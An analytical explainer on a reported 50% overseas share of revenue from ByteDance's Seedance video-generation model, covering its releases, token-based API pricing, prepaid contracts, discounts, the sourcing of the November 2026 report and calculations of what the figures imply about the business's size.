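# The reported 50% overseas share of revenue from ByteDance's Seedance video model

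## What Seedance is and how ByteDance charges for it

The technology outlet 36Kr reported on 3 November 2026 that half of the revenue from Seedance, the video-generation model of the Chinese company ByteDance, now comes from outside China. A person close to ByteDance's cloud business told 36Kr that overseas revenue had grown nearly fivefold in six months. The report gave no monetary figures, as TechNode pointed out in *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026).

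ByteDance created TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Its research group, Seed, trains Seedance, a family of video models. A user describes a scene in words and can add pictures, video clips or sound recordings for the model to follow. Within minutes, the model returns a short clip with matching speech, music and sound effects. The heaviest users in China are companies that mass-produce short dramas, the cheap serials that people watch on their phones, but advertisers, online shops and hobbyists also use Seedance.

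### The releases

The first version dates from June 2025. Its technical report, *Seedance 1.0* (2025), describes a model that made video from text or a still image, could cut between several shots, and needed 41.4 seconds on an Nvidia L20 chip to make a five-second clip. Seedance 1.5 Pro added sound. *TREND-10K* (2026), a paper on judging video quality, dates that version to 16 December 2025.

Neither version earned much. Cheng's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, the English edition of a 36Kr article from July 2026, ranks both around fourth in the world market. In China they trailed Kling, the video model from ByteDance's rival Kuaishou. One producer told 36Kr that their company had used Seedance perhaps a few hundred times in a year and spent most of its money on Kling. Almost all of the revenue behind the November percentages must therefore date from 2026.

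ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026. It accepts text, images, audio and video together and makes clips of up to 15 seconds, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0*. Short-drama producers told 36Kr that it beat existing models at telling a story over several shots, keeping characters consistent from shot to shot and matching sound to picture. In June ByteDance added a cheaper "mini" version and 4K output.

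Seedance 2.5 followed on 31 July. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), it can generate up to 30 seconds of video in one pass, using up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references. Users can also change a marked section of a clip without regenerating the rest. The newest release, Seedance 2.5 flash, came out on 12 November; it is twice as fast and costs about a third less. Filmmaker Junie Lau has said that Seedance 3.0 will arrive in late December, but ByteDance had not announced a release date or the model's capabilities when TechNode published *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026).

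### Who sells it

ByteDance sells Seedance to companies in China through Volcano Engine, its cloud business, and to companies elsewhere through BytePlus, its overseas cloud brand. Both sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and meters those requests for billing.

Individuals mostly use Seedance through ByteDance's apps: the chatbot Doubao, the video editor CapCut (Jianying in China), and an image and video studio called Jimeng in China and Dreamina abroad. The apps charge through subscriptions and credits. During the Lunar New Year rush of 2026, the wait for a clip reached ten hours, but paying users could skip the queue. Cheng counts these users as the first source of Seedance 2.0's revenue. The November figures came from someone close to Volcano Engine, which serves companies, so it is unclear whether they include this consumer revenue.

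Other firms resell the model. Higgsfield, a platform that offers several companies' models, charges $0.30 per second of Seedance 2.0 video, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That is about twice BytePlus's own rate, calculated below. ByteDance's revenue from such a sale is what the reseller pays, which is much less than the end customer spends.

### Tokens and the price of a second

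The API charges by the token. In a language model a token is a fragment of text; for Seedance it measures an amount of moving picture. Pika's *Seedance 2.5*, a reseller's price page, gives the formula:

tokens = width × height × frames per second × seconds ÷ 1,024

One second of video at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second comes to 21,600 tokens. Doubling the length doubles the bill, and so does doubling the number of pixels if the rate stays the same.

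In March 2026, Volcano Engine published its first prices for Seedance 2.0, which were 46 yuan per million tokens for a request without video input and 28 yuan for a request with it, such as an edit. TechNode reported that a 15-second clip uses about 308,880 tokens. At the 46-yuan rate, the clip costs 14.2 yuan, or 0.95 yuan a second, which the Chinese press rounded up to one yuan. The clip uses 20,592 tokens a second, slightly below the 21,600 above. A frame of 1248 by 704 pixels would account for the difference exactly.

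Seedance 2.5 costs 70 yuan per million tokens without video input and 42 yuan with it, according to the Chinese technology site 站长之家, which reported the opening of the API on 7 August. In a BytePlus example reproduced by the reseller CometAPI, a five-second 720p clip costs $1.156 at $10.70 per million tokens, which works out to 108,000 tokens, or 21,600 a second. At that rate, the same 15-second clip on Seedance 2.5 uses 324,000 tokens and costs 22.7 yuan, or 1.51 yuan a second, about 60% more than on 2.0. A full 30-second clip costs 45.4 yuan.

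*火山引擎发布Seedance 2.5 flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, puts the flash version at about 0.99 yuan a second, 34% below the full model. The full model would therefore be about 1.50 yuan a second, which confirms the earlier calculation.

In late August, CometAPI quoted BytePlus's list prices for Seedance 2.5 as $10.70 and $6.40. Other resellers' prices fit those figures closely. Pika charges $11.235, exactly 5% more than $10.70, and the two rates in Segmind's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing* equal BytePlus's divided by 0.95. Multiplying the rates in Segmind's *Seedance 2.0 Pricing* by 0.95 suggests that BytePlus charges $7.00 and $4.30 for the older model. The table compares BytePlus's dollar prices with the Chinese prices, converted at the late-July rate of 6.78 yuan to the dollar.

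| List price per million tokens | Volcano Engine | The same in dollars | BytePlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5, no video input | 70 yuan | $10.32 | $10.70 |
| Seedance 2.5, with video input | 42 yuan | $6.19 | $6.40 |
| Seedance 2.0, no video input | 46 yuan | $6.78 | $7.00 (inferred) |
| Seedance 2.0, with video input | 28 yuan | $4.13 | $4.30 (inferred) |

The gap in list prices is 3% or 4%, small enough for a shift in the exchange rate to close it, so higher list prices abroad don't explain the overseas half of revenue. If foreign customers bring in half the money, they either generate about half the video or pay more for it in some other way, such as by choosing more expensive versions or getting smaller discounts.

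Actual bills also depend on video input and resolution. Requests with video input have a lower rate per token, but the customer pays for the seconds of video supplied as well as the seconds generated. BytePlus's example prices for a five-second 720p result range from $1.244 to $4.838, which at $6.40 per million tokens means 9 to 35 seconds of billed video. An edit can therefore cost four times as much as a new clip of the same length. Segmind charges less per token for 4K than for 720p, but a 4K frame has nine times as many pixels, so a second of 4K video still costs about five times as much.

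### The 10-million-yuan contracts

Large Chinese customers faced conditions beyond the list price. According to Cheng, Volcano Engine opened Seedance 2.0 to all companies in April 2026, but to get the full version a customer had to sign an annual contract worth at least 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) and pay up front. Wallstreetcn's *Seedance 2.0 Officially Opens with 120 Trillion Tokens as a Base* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that Volcano Engine had imposed the 10-million-yuan minimum during the trial that began in February and dropped it on 2 April in favour of payment by use.

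Both can be right, because they describe different products. On 2 April, Volcano Engine opened a restricted version without the minimum. A new customer could run only ten requests at a time, could not have the limit raised, and could not use real human faces or custom avatars. It also had to put down a deposit of about 1 million yuan, which it could spend only in stages under a one-year framework. The full version kept the minimum but lifted the two restrictions that matter most to a drama producer, by allowing customers to run many requests at once and use the licensed likenesses of real people.

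The dates support Wallstreetcn on one point, that the minimum existed before April. Zhou Zhipeng, co-founder of the production company Small Design, told 36Kr that Volcano Engine's salespeople called six times during one hike in March, and that he decided to sign the next day. Zhou had hesitated because the money would tie the company to one model for a year, even if rivals released better ones, but he expected to use 20 or 30 million yuan's worth. COL Group, Jiuzhou Wenhua and Jiangyou Wenhua, all large drama producers, also paid. Some companies put in 50 million yuan at once, while smaller ones tried to pool their orders to reach the threshold. At 0.95 yuan a second, 10 million yuan buys about 2,900 hours of 720p video, including discarded takes.

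Volcano Engine said the restrictions were meant to protect copyright and people's likenesses. The concern about likenesses followed an incident in the February trial, when the model recreated a person's voice from a single photograph of their face and ByteDance suspended the use of real people as references. Wallstreetcn also saw a commercial motive, since the terms reserved the most valuable features for rich customers and pushed small teams towards resellers.

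Prepayment could have affected the November percentages, depending on when ByteDance counts the money. If it counts the money when it arrives, Chinese revenue would have jumped in March and April and then fallen, raising the overseas share by the autumn even without new demand abroad. If it counts the money as customers use their credit, which is the usual accounting practice, prepayment would not have this effect.

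### Discounts and margins

Seedance sold at full price for the first half of the year. Cheng reports that even ByteDance's own businesses got no discount. Discounts had appeared by September, when a reseller told the Chinese business site 钛媒体, in *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*, that Seedance 2.0 was available for as little as 55% of list price and Seedance 2.5 for 88%. The reseller attributed the discounts to pressure from H3, a cheaper video model that the Chinese company MiniMax released on 31 July. Abroad, Pika ran a promotion with BytePlus that took 24% off Seedance 2.5 at 1080p until mid-September.

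Uneven discounts alone would shift the revenue share. If customers in China and abroad generated equal amounts of video with Seedance 2.0, but the Chinese customers paid 55% of list price and the foreign ones paid full price, the foreign customers would supply about 65% of the revenue. This is an extreme case, since 55% was the lowest price on offer and not the average, but it shows that overseas customers could supply half the revenue without generating half the video.

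Reports differ on Seedance 2.0's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, mainly computing. LatePost, a Chinese business publication, reported 70%, while several people in the industry gave 36Kr an estimate of 90%. At the list price of 0.95 yuan a second, a 70% margin would mean a cost of about 0.28 yuan a second, and a 90% margin would mean less than 0.10 yuan.

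Tan Dai, the head of Volcano Engine, replied that outsiders pay too much attention to Seedance's profits and that the margin is not actually so high. In the Chinese original, *毛利率或达90%，中国第一台大模型印钞机启动了* (2026), which Zhang Yuxin and Deng Yongyi wrote for 36Kr, his remark comes straight after the 90% estimate. He was plainly rejecting that number, but it is unclear whether he also thought 70% was too high. (The English edition calls him "Tan Daize", apparently because it joined his name to the next word in the Chinese, *ze*, roughly "for his part".) Tan gave no figure of his own, and as the head of a sales business he has little reason to advertise a high margin to customers who are asking for discounts.

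A high margin is at least plausible. An entrepreneur told 36Kr that generating video takes a lot of computation but needs less memory bandwidth than running a language model, so cheaper Chinese chips can do the work. Tan also said in June that Volcano Engine had tuned its systems to use more low-end chips, according to 第一财经's *火山引擎谭待：Seedance2.0收入没有传言那么高* (2026), an interview report from a Chinese financial outlet. The autumn discounts don't show which margin estimate is right, because ByteDance could afford them under either. At 55% of list price, a 70% margin would fall to about 45%, and a 90% margin to about 82%.

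## The November 2026 report and its sources

Zhineng Yongxian (智能涌现), 36Kr's publication on AI, published the figures on 3 November 2026, and other Chinese outlets repeated them before 5 p.m. that day. Its report gave two figures on overseas revenue and made several statements about customers in China. It also linked the overseas growth to agreements ByteDance and TikTok reached with Hollywood copyright holders in August.

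### The claims and who made them

In *消息称字节Seedance海外收入占比已达50%*, 杨 (2026) retold the report at length for the technology site DoNews. 杨 wrote that Zhineng Yongxian had "exclusively learned" that the overseas share of revenue had reached 50%, but did not indicate who supplied the number. For the growth figure, 杨 cited a person close to Volcano Engine, who said that overseas revenue had risen by nearly five times in the past six months.

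That description would fit an employee, a business partner or someone who handles publicity. Foreign companies buy through BytePlus, so the figures must have come, directly or at second hand, from someone who could see sales both in China and abroad.

Cheng's *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine’s MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth* relayed an earlier 36Kr exclusive that also relied on a person close to Volcano Engine. It concerned the unit's annual revenue target for model-as-a-service (MaaS), the business of selling the use of hosted AI models. Volcano Engine had been raising that target almost every month. Someone who can follow an internal target that closely has real access, but may also want good news about Volcano Engine to get out.

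36Kr reported that internet companies were still Seedance's main customers in China. Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, ranks in the top three by tokens used and revenue contributed, and the video site Bilibili ranks in the top ten. TechNode attributed these ranks to "people familiar with the business". The Chinese term, 知情人士, can mean one person or several, so the ranks may come from the same person as the growth figure.

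Tencent is a surprising customer because it develops AI models itself; TechNode reported the launch of its Hy4 model the same day as the Seedance story. Tencent's rank doesn't show how much it pays, but a rough estimate is possible from the spring contracts, in which some companies prepaid 50 million yuan for Seedance 2.0. If at least three companies did so and have since used up the money, each of the top three customers has brought in at least that much.

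The emphasis on internet companies is harder to reconcile with 36Kr's own July reporting, in which producers of short dramas were the heaviest users. 36Kr's source may have counted those producers as internet companies, or the mix of customers may have changed. 钛媒体 declared in a September headline that the market for AI short dramas had peaked, and large platforms may have kept buying while small studios cut back. The ranks alone can't show which explanation is right, because they cover only two companies.

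凤凰网's *Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026) also claims that more than a quarter of customers, by number, are in what Chinese officials and companies call the real economy. The industries listed are manufacturing, retail, business services, education, health care, telecoms, cars and energy. 杨 left out this claim, which appears in a paragraph about the domestic market and so probably refers only to Chinese customers.

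A quarter of customers can bring in a very small share of revenue. If these companies were 26% of customers and each spent a tenth as much as the average other customer, they would bring in about 3% of revenue. The claim is evidence that many kinds of business have tried Seedance, but it gives a car maker that commissions one advertisement the same weight as Tencent.

### What "nearly five times" means

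The Chinese phrase for the growth, 增长近5倍, literally means that revenue grew by nearly five times its earlier level, to nearly six times that level. TechNode translated it as "nearly fivefold", which most English readers will take to mean that revenue is now nearly five times what it was. Chinese writers sometimes use the phrase in this looser sense too, so the translation may be correct.

If overseas revenue was 100 six months earlier, it would now be just under 600 on the literal reading and just under 500 on the looser one. Steady growth to 600 would require about 35% a month, with revenue doubling about every ten weeks. Reaching 500 would require about 31% a month, with revenue doubling about every eleven weeks. Both rates are very fast, and the choice of reading matters mainly for estimating the spring share from today's.

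A larger uncertainty is which periods the source was comparing. The natural reading is that monthly revenue grew five- or sixfold over about half a year, say from April to October. But "the past six months" could also mean that total revenue from May to October was five or six times the total for the previous six months.

Seedance 2.0 launched in February, so the earlier of those two periods includes more than three months without it. Even if overseas customers had spent the same amount every month since the launch, the second total would be more than twice the first. Growth of five or six times would still be impressive, but part of it would come from the model being available for longer in the second period. None of the outlets that carried the figure explained which comparison the source meant.

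### One source or several

Many outlets, including 凤凰网, DoNews, TechNode and the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報), credited 36Kr. The Journal's *AI丨字節Seedance據報海外收入佔比50%* repeats the share, the growth and the two customer ranks. These retellings add no evidence that the numbers are right.

Two other outlets presented the story as their own, without mentioning 36Kr. In *Seedance海外收入占比已达50% 腾讯位列Seedance中国区客户前三*, 李 (2026) reported for National Business Daily that a person close to Volcano Engine had given its reporter the figures. Writing for the financial outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), 吕 (2026) cited an industry insider in *Seedance海外收入半年近5倍增长，腾讯位列国内客户前三* and added that Tencent had not yet responded.

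| Item | Published, Beijing time | Source credited |
|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网 | 3 November, 16:54 | Zhineng Yongxian |
| 吕, Yicai | 3 November, 18:43 | An industry insider |
| 李, National Business Daily | 3 November, 18:47 | A person close to Volcano Engine |
| 杨, DoNews | 3 November, 20:45 | Zhineng Yongxian |
| TechNode | 4 November, 15:58 | Zhineng Yongxian |

The wording of the three reports makes it unlikely that the newsrooms had three separate sources. 李's sentence on the 50% share matches, character for character, the one that 杨 credits to Zhineng Yongxian. The sentence on six-month growth, the clause that calls internet companies the main customers, and the long clause that ranks Tencent and Bilibili also match exactly. 杨 published two hours after 李 and could in principle have borrowed from National Business Daily, but 凤凰网 had already printed the growth sentence, and nearly the same clause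 on the ranks, almost two hours before 李's item appeared.

吕's version is shorter and reworded, but it also places Tencent in the top three of "Seedance's China-region customers" (Seedance中国区客户). The phrase sounds like a sales department's category for its accounts, and reporters who heard the news in separate conversations would probably not all have used it.

The same sentences could have reached several newsrooms in a few ways. Someone at or near Volcano Engine may have sent reporters a prepared text, with 36Kr getting it first. The other two reporters may instead have read 36Kr's story, confirmed it with their own contacts, and reused its wording. Or a newsroom in a hurry might have copied the story and described the source vaguely. The four-minute gap between 吕 and 李 fits a prepared text, but it also fits two competitors rushing to report the same news.

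A contact who checked the numbers and agreed with them would be a second source, though from the same side of the business. If all three stories drew on a prepared text, they would amount to a single statement by an interested party. 李's item suggests a single origin even for the separate claims, because it attributes the customer ranks to the same person who gave the revenue figures.

Apart from Tencent's lack of response, neither the National Business Daily item nor the Yicai item adds a fact to 36Kr's report. Original detail would be the best sign of independent reporting. An exact share such as 48%, the months behind the growth figure or the name of a foreign customer would have shown that their sources knew something 36Kr had not printed. A reporter could also settle whether the reports are independent by explaining when the contact spoke and whether the figures arrived in writing. If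 it emerged that other outlets ran the same sentences that day without crediting 36Kr, the most likely explanation would be that someone had circulated a text.

For now, it is safest to treat the 50% share and the growth as one unnamed source's account. Both numbers could still be true, since a person with access to the sales figures could know them and would risk embarrassment inside the company by inventing them. Selective reporting is a greater concern, because Volcano Engine benefits from reports that its foreign sales are soaring and that even Tencent buys its product. A source who wanted to help could choose the most flattering month and the broadest definition of "overseas" without saying anything untrue.

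### ByteDance's silence

None of these items includes a comment from ByteDance. 吕 wrote that Tencent had not responded but said nothing similar about ByteDance, which is odd if the reporter had approached both companies.

In June, Volcano Engine's Tan Dai said publicly that Seedance 2.0's revenue was not as high as rumoured, and Tan later disputed estimates of its margin. Tan might have pushed back again if the November report's overseas share had been far too high. But the earlier rumours could irritate customers by suggesting that they were overpaying, and a high overseas share would not, so ByteDance had little reason to correct the figure if it was only somewhat too high.

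Tan has also given an on-the-record figure that is easy to confuse with the November one. In the July article by Cheng, Tan told 36Kr that Seedance brings in more than half of Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue this year. The November figure is the overseas share of Seedance's own revenue, so neither figure can be used to confirm the other.

Later coverage omitted the figure. On 11 November, IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似 Meta Muse 的 AI 助手* relayed a Bloomberg report on a meeting at which ByteDance co-founder Zhang Yiming set out plans for the company's AI teams. The article described video generation as the field in which ByteDance has a real lead, and Seedance as a commercial success, but gave no revenue share. It also mentioned that OpenAI's closure of its video app Sora had left room in the market.

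ByteDance has since spoken publicly about its models at least twice. On 4 December, ByteDance's Volcano Engine warned customers against unauthorised resellers of Seedance, according to IT之家's *字节火山引擎：有群众因购买非官方 Seedance API 被诈骗 700 余万*. Shanghai police had told the company that buyers of unofficial access had lost more than 7 million yuan to fraud. Volcano Engine named five companies it was acting against and said it had pursued more than 100 cases of resale in six months. The statement did not include ByteDance's revenue from Seedance.

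The next day Zhu Wenjia, one of the leaders of Seed, gave a talk on the group's research. 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐* calls the talk a rare instance of ByteDance publicly discussing its own models. In that coverage, Zhu discussed Chinese chips, the drawbacks of training on other companies' model outputs, and the gap between ByteDance and the leading American labs, but not Seedance's revenue. By then, a month had passed without anyone publicly confirming, correcting or updating the 50% share.

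### Missing details

36Kr did not say what period the 50% covers. The Chinese wording, that the share "has reached" half, suggests a recent month or quarter. Overseas revenue was growing so quickly that the share for all of 2026 would then be lower, unless Chinese revenue had grown just as fast.

It is also unclear whether the revenue includes the app subscriptions or sales to ByteDance's own businesses, which got no discount on Seedance and so presumably pay for it, at least in the company's internal accounts. If CapCut's overseas operation pays Volcano Engine or BytePlus for each clip its users make, ByteDance could be counting transfers between its own departments as overseas revenue.

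"Overseas" could also mean several things. ByteDance could assign a sale to a market by the customer's billing address, by where the requests come from, or by whether Volcano Engine or BytePlus signed the contract. A Chinese drama company that makes serials for American viewers and buys from Volcano Engine would count as domestic under any of these definitions if its staff work in China. If the same company bought through a subsidiary in Singapore, its spending could count as overseas. Sales in Hong Kong might count as either domestic or overseas.

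Resale also blurs the split between Chinese and overseas revenue. If ByteDance assigns revenue by the address on the account, a foreign user who buys access from a reseller in China adds to Chinese revenue, and a Chinese user who buys through a foreign platform adds to overseas revenue. The about 100 cases that Volcano Engine pursued show that unofficial resale is common, but not how much of it crosses the border.

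The story gives details about Tencent and Bilibili but names no foreign customer or country. It also gives no amount of money, so half of Seedance's revenue could be a modest sum or a very large one. The most useful outside figures for narrowing that range are the published estimates of Volcano Engine's revenue from AI models.

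## What the percentages imply about the size of the business

Together, a 50% share and a growth rate limit what the business could have looked like six months earlier, though they don't give an amount in yuan. Describing the earlier business more precisely would also require knowing how much Seedance's revenue in China grew over those six months.

### From today's share to the earlier one

Suppose overseas revenue is now 1 unit a month. Since the overseas share is 50%, revenue in China is also 1 unit, and the total is 2. Let *g* be the factor by which overseas revenue grew in six months, and *d* the factor for revenue in China. Six months ago, overseas revenue was 1/g, Chinese revenue was 1/d, and the total was the sum of the two. It follows that:

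overseas share six months earlier = (1/g) ÷ (1/g + 1/d) = d ÷ (d + g)

growth in total revenue = 2 ÷ (1/g + 1/d)

If overseas revenue grew fivefold (g = 5) and Chinese revenue doubled (d = 2), for example, overseas revenue rose from 0.2 to 1 and Chinese revenue from 0.5 to 1. The overseas share started at 28.6% (0.2 out of 0.7), and total revenue grew from 0.7 to 2, or to 2.86 times its starting level.

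The table uses both 5 and 6 for g, because the Chinese phrase for the growth allows either reading.

| Overseas growth (g) | Growth in China (d) | Overseas share six months earlier | Growth in total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | none (1) | 16.7% | 1.67 times |
| 5 times | 2 times | 28.6% | 2.86 times |
| 5 times | 2.5 times | 33.3% | 3.33 times |
| 6 times | none (1) | 14.3% | 1.71 times |
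| 6 times | 2 times | 25.0% | 3.00 times |
| 6 times | 3 times | 33.3% | 4.00 times |

The source said overseas revenue rose "nearly" fivefold, so the true factor is a little lower, but using 4.8 instead of 5 raises the earlier overseas share by less than one percentage point. Growth in China affects the estimate of total growth much more. If Chinese revenue was flat, a fivefold rise overseas means total revenue grew by only two-thirds. If Chinese revenue grew two and a half times, total revenue more than tripled.

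Chinese revenue could even have fallen. If it halved while overseas revenue grew fivefold, the overseas share would have risen from 9% to 50% and total revenue would have shrunk by about a tenth. Chinese revenue can't have grown as fast as overseas revenue, because the overseas share would then have been 50% all along, and according to the report, Seedance had newly reached that level.

The evidence on Chinese growth is mixed. Cheng quoted a person close to Volcano Engine as saying that the unit's daily token use was rising by nearly 40% a month in the spring. Six months at that pace would multiply it by 7.5, more than the reported growth abroad, so Seedance's Chinese revenue must have grown much more slowly than that. One likely reason is that Seedance had few customers left to win in its best market, short-drama companies. Cheng put its reach among them at about 95% by early June, so further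 growth there had to come mostly from existing customers making more video. Discounts in the autumn would then have reduced revenue per second of video.

### The 1 billion yuan a month

The best-known estimate of Seedance's revenue comes from 36Kr. In the article that Cheng adapted in June, several people from major technology companies said that Seedance 2.0 alone could bring Volcano Engine more than 1 billion yuan (about $147 million) a month, and that this was still rising. At the list price of 0.95 yuan a second, 1 billion yuan buys about 292,000 hours of 720p video.

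Seedance's reported revenue, about 33 million yuan a day, is also far more than ByteDance earned from Doubao, its most popular AI app. IT之家 relayed a LatePost report that Doubao, with more than 200 million daily users, took in less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping commissions.

The sourcing is weak because "major technology companies" could mean ByteDance, or it could mean competitors or large customers, who would have been estimating from outside. On 23 June, Volcano Engine's Tan Dai told reporters that all the circulating figures for Seedance 2.0's revenue were wrong and too high, according to 第一财经.

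Some of those numbers also contradict each other. 第一财经 reported a rumour that Seedance earned 33 to 40 million yuan a day and a claim that makers of AI short dramas and comic-style dramas spent 40 million yuan a day on it. If both were true, drama producers would account for all of Seedance's revenue or more, and none would come from advertisers, online shops or anyone abroad. Tan said that film and short drama made up only a small part of the model's use, and mentioned manufacturing, self-driving cars and robotics companies that use Seedance to create training data. Tan had a commercial interest in presenting a broad customer base, but was right that the numbers could not all be correct.

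Prepayment could explain why well-placed people gave too high a number. If a hundred customers signed the 10-million-yuan annual contracts in one month, Volcano Engine would receive 1 billion yuan in cash but recognize it as revenue only over the following year. It would need 1,200 contracts of this minimum size to earn 1 billion yuan in revenue every month.

It is also unclear whether the billion includes consumer spending. A strategy employee at a large company estimated for 36Kr that ByteDance's image and video studio took in 140 million yuan in March and 210 to 220 million in April, nearly all of it from Seedance 2.0. Cheng's English edition calls the studio Dreamina, but the Chinese text, reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *揭秘字节 Seedance* (2026), calls it Jimeng, so the estimate probably describes spending in China. If the November percentage excluded this revenue, the true overseas share could be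 several points lower. For example, if companies at home and abroad each spent 1 billion yuan a month on Seedance, adding 215 million yuan of Chinese consumer spending would reduce the overseas share from 50% to 45%, though consumer spending abroad would raise it again.

By the end of June, a figure of $2 billion in annual recurring revenue for Seedance was also circulating, but its origin is unclear. That is about 1.13 billion yuan a month, so it may be 36Kr's monthly figure multiplied by twelve. Unless it came from someone with separate knowledge of the accounts, it doesn't make the monthly figure more certain.

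### Volcano Engine's target

Volcano Engine's revenue target gives a second, rougher way to estimate the size of the business. According to Cheng, the unit had about 1.5 billion yuan in model-as-a-service (MaaS) revenue in 2025. At the end of that year it aimed for 10 billion yuan in 2026, and by April it had raised the target to 15 billion. 36Kr's sources expected further increases, but 15 billion yuan appears to be the latest reported target.

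In July, Tan put Seedance's share of MaaS revenue at more than half. If that held through December and the unit exactly met its target, Seedance's 2026 revenue would be more than 7.5 billion yuan, or an average of about 700 million yuan a month from the launch of Seedance 2.0 in February.

This figure is lower than 36Kr's but of the same order of magnitude, and it partly relies on a named executive. It also depends on a sales target, which shows what managers were aiming for, not what customers paid. A unit that raises its target almost every month may be growing faster than it expected, or its managers may be using the target to push the sales staff. Tan's statement doesn't establish the amount, because "more than half" would be equally true of a much smaller business.

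### An illustration in yuan

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of what Seedance earns, and assumes that its total revenue was 1 billion yuan a month six months before the November report. The last column of the table then gives today's monthly revenue in billions of yuan, from 1.67 to 4. Half of that, about 830 million to 2 billion yuan a month, would be from overseas. At 6.78 yuan to the dollar, overseas revenue would be $123 million to $295 million a month, or about $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year.

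The result scales with the starting figure. If Tan was right and actual monthly revenue in the spring was, for example, 500 million yuan, monthly overseas revenue today would be between about 420 million and 1 billion yuan.

Volcano Engine's target makes the top of the illustrated range hard to believe. If Seedance earned 1 billion yuan in April and its revenue grew fourfold by October at a steady monthly rate, it would have earned about 15.5 billion yuan in those seven months, more than Volcano Engine hoped to earn from all its models for the whole year. In the slowest case in the table, with no growth in China and fivefold growth overseas, the total for the same months would be about 9.2 billion yuan.

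Volcano Engine could have beaten its April target by a wide margin, since it had already raised that target by half. But to reach the upper part of the range, Seedance's revenue would have needed to grow very fast both in China and abroad, from a spring figure that Tan had called too high. The lower half of the range, roughly 0.8 to 1.4 billion yuan a month from overseas, depends on fewer assumptions, though the true amount would be lower if the spring figure was inflated.

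### How much came from abroad in the spring

With a reliable overseas share for the spring, readers could use the table in reverse to work out how fast Chinese revenue grew. A share of about one-sixth would mean Chinese revenue barely grew, while a share of one-third would mean it grew two and a half or three times.

One report suggests that the overseas share was low at first. In *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔*, 王 wrote on 4 June that Seedance's monthly revenue had passed 1 billion yuan before the overseas API was fully open. 王 inferred from the state of the API, not from sales figures, that the revenue came mainly from China and some other Asian markets. This can't be converted into an overseas percentage, because revenue from Asian markets outside China would also count as overseas.

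Wang's premise seems to conflict with an earlier announcement. ByteDance opened the API to companies and developers in China on 14 April, and BytePlus launched it abroad at the same time, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026). BytePlus may have started with only some countries or features, in which case both accounts would be true.

The launch date also affects the growth figure. If the source compared October with April, its starting month included only about two weeks of overseas API sales, when many customers would still have been testing the model. Suppose overseas customers spent 50 million yuan in the second half of April and kept spending at the same rate. A full month would bring in 100 million yuan, doubling revenue without any increase in daily spending. To reach five times the April total, daily spending would have to grow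 only two and a half times. Comparing October with May would avoid most of this problem. The problem would also be smaller if the November figures include revenue from apps, because ByteDance had already brought Seedance 2.0 to CapCut outside China in late March.

### The overseas share of calls

Another published figure would put the starting share higher. In *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽*, 赵 (2026) wrote that the overseas share of calls to Seedance 2.0 had grown from a third to a half by the end of June, but elsewhere in the article put the share at "close to" 50%. Calls are requests to the model, so the figure measures use, not revenue. 钛媒体 republished the article, written for the business outlet 蓝洞商业, on 10 August.

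赵 didn't name a source for the figure or say when the share had been a third. Only ByteDance can count all the calls, so if the number is genuine, it must have come from inside the company. It could have reached 赵 through a sales presentation, an employee or another article.

Another reason for caution is 赵's statement in the article that Seedance accounted for more than 40% of the tokens used on Volcano Engine. In June, ByteDance reported that its Doubao models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day, according to 第一财经. Forty percent of that would be 72 trillion tokens. At 46 yuan per million, they would cost 3.3 billion yuan a day, over three times what Seedance was rumoured to earn in a month. At the same price, 1 billion yuan a month would pay for only about 0.7 trillion tokens a day, or 0.4% of the 180 trillion.

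The 40% could still be right for a narrower total, such as the tokens that outside companies buy from Volcano Engine, since ByteDance's own apps probably use a large part of the 180 trillion. It could also be a garbled version of a share of revenue. Zhao didn't define it. The share of calls is also undefined. It might cover all requests or only those made through the API, and might or might not include use by ByteDance's own apps.

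If the claim is accurate, overseas use had already caught up with Chinese use four months before the November report, which matters for deciding what caused the growth. This wouldn't mean that revenue was evenly split in June.

### Why calls and revenue can differ

One call can cost many times as much as another. Seedance 2.0 mini, released in June, costs about 0.5 yuan for a second of 720p video, half the price of the standard model, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】Seedance 2.0 mini發布，單秒生成成本降低約50%* (2026). From 7 August to 7 September, Volcano Engine cut the price of mini to 40% of its list price, or about 0.2 yuan a second, and the "fast" version of Seedance 2.0 to 75%, or about 0.6 yuan a second. 站长之家's *火山引擎上线 Seedance2.5，视频直出时长拉到30秒* reported both offers on the day they began.

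A five-second clip on mini therefore cost about 1 yuan during the promotion, while a 30-second clip on Seedance 2.5 cost about 45 yuan, though each counts as one call. A Chinese online shop producing thousands of short product clips could make far more calls than a foreign advertising agency and still spend less.

The two shares together show how much an average call brings in. If *r* is the overseas share of revenue and *c* is the overseas share of calls, then:

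revenue per overseas call ÷ revenue per Chinese call = [r ÷ (1 − r)] ÷ [c ÷ (1 − c)]

If overseas customers supply half the revenue and make half the calls, an average call earns the same amount in China and abroad. If they made only a third of the calls, each of their calls would earn twice as much as a Chinese one on average. If they made 60% of the calls, each would earn a third less than a Chinese one.

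Revenue per call could be equal even if prices differed. Foreign customers might pay more per second but make shorter clips, or get no discount but choose cheaper versions. The share of tokens would account for length and resolution, but not for discounts or differences between versions.

The published shares can't go directly into the formula because they cover different periods and probably different products. The share of calls covers Seedance 2.0 until the end of June. The revenue share dates from the autumn, when customers could also buy Seedance 2.5, which cost about 60% more per second. The mix of versions and the discounts could also have changed in either market since June.

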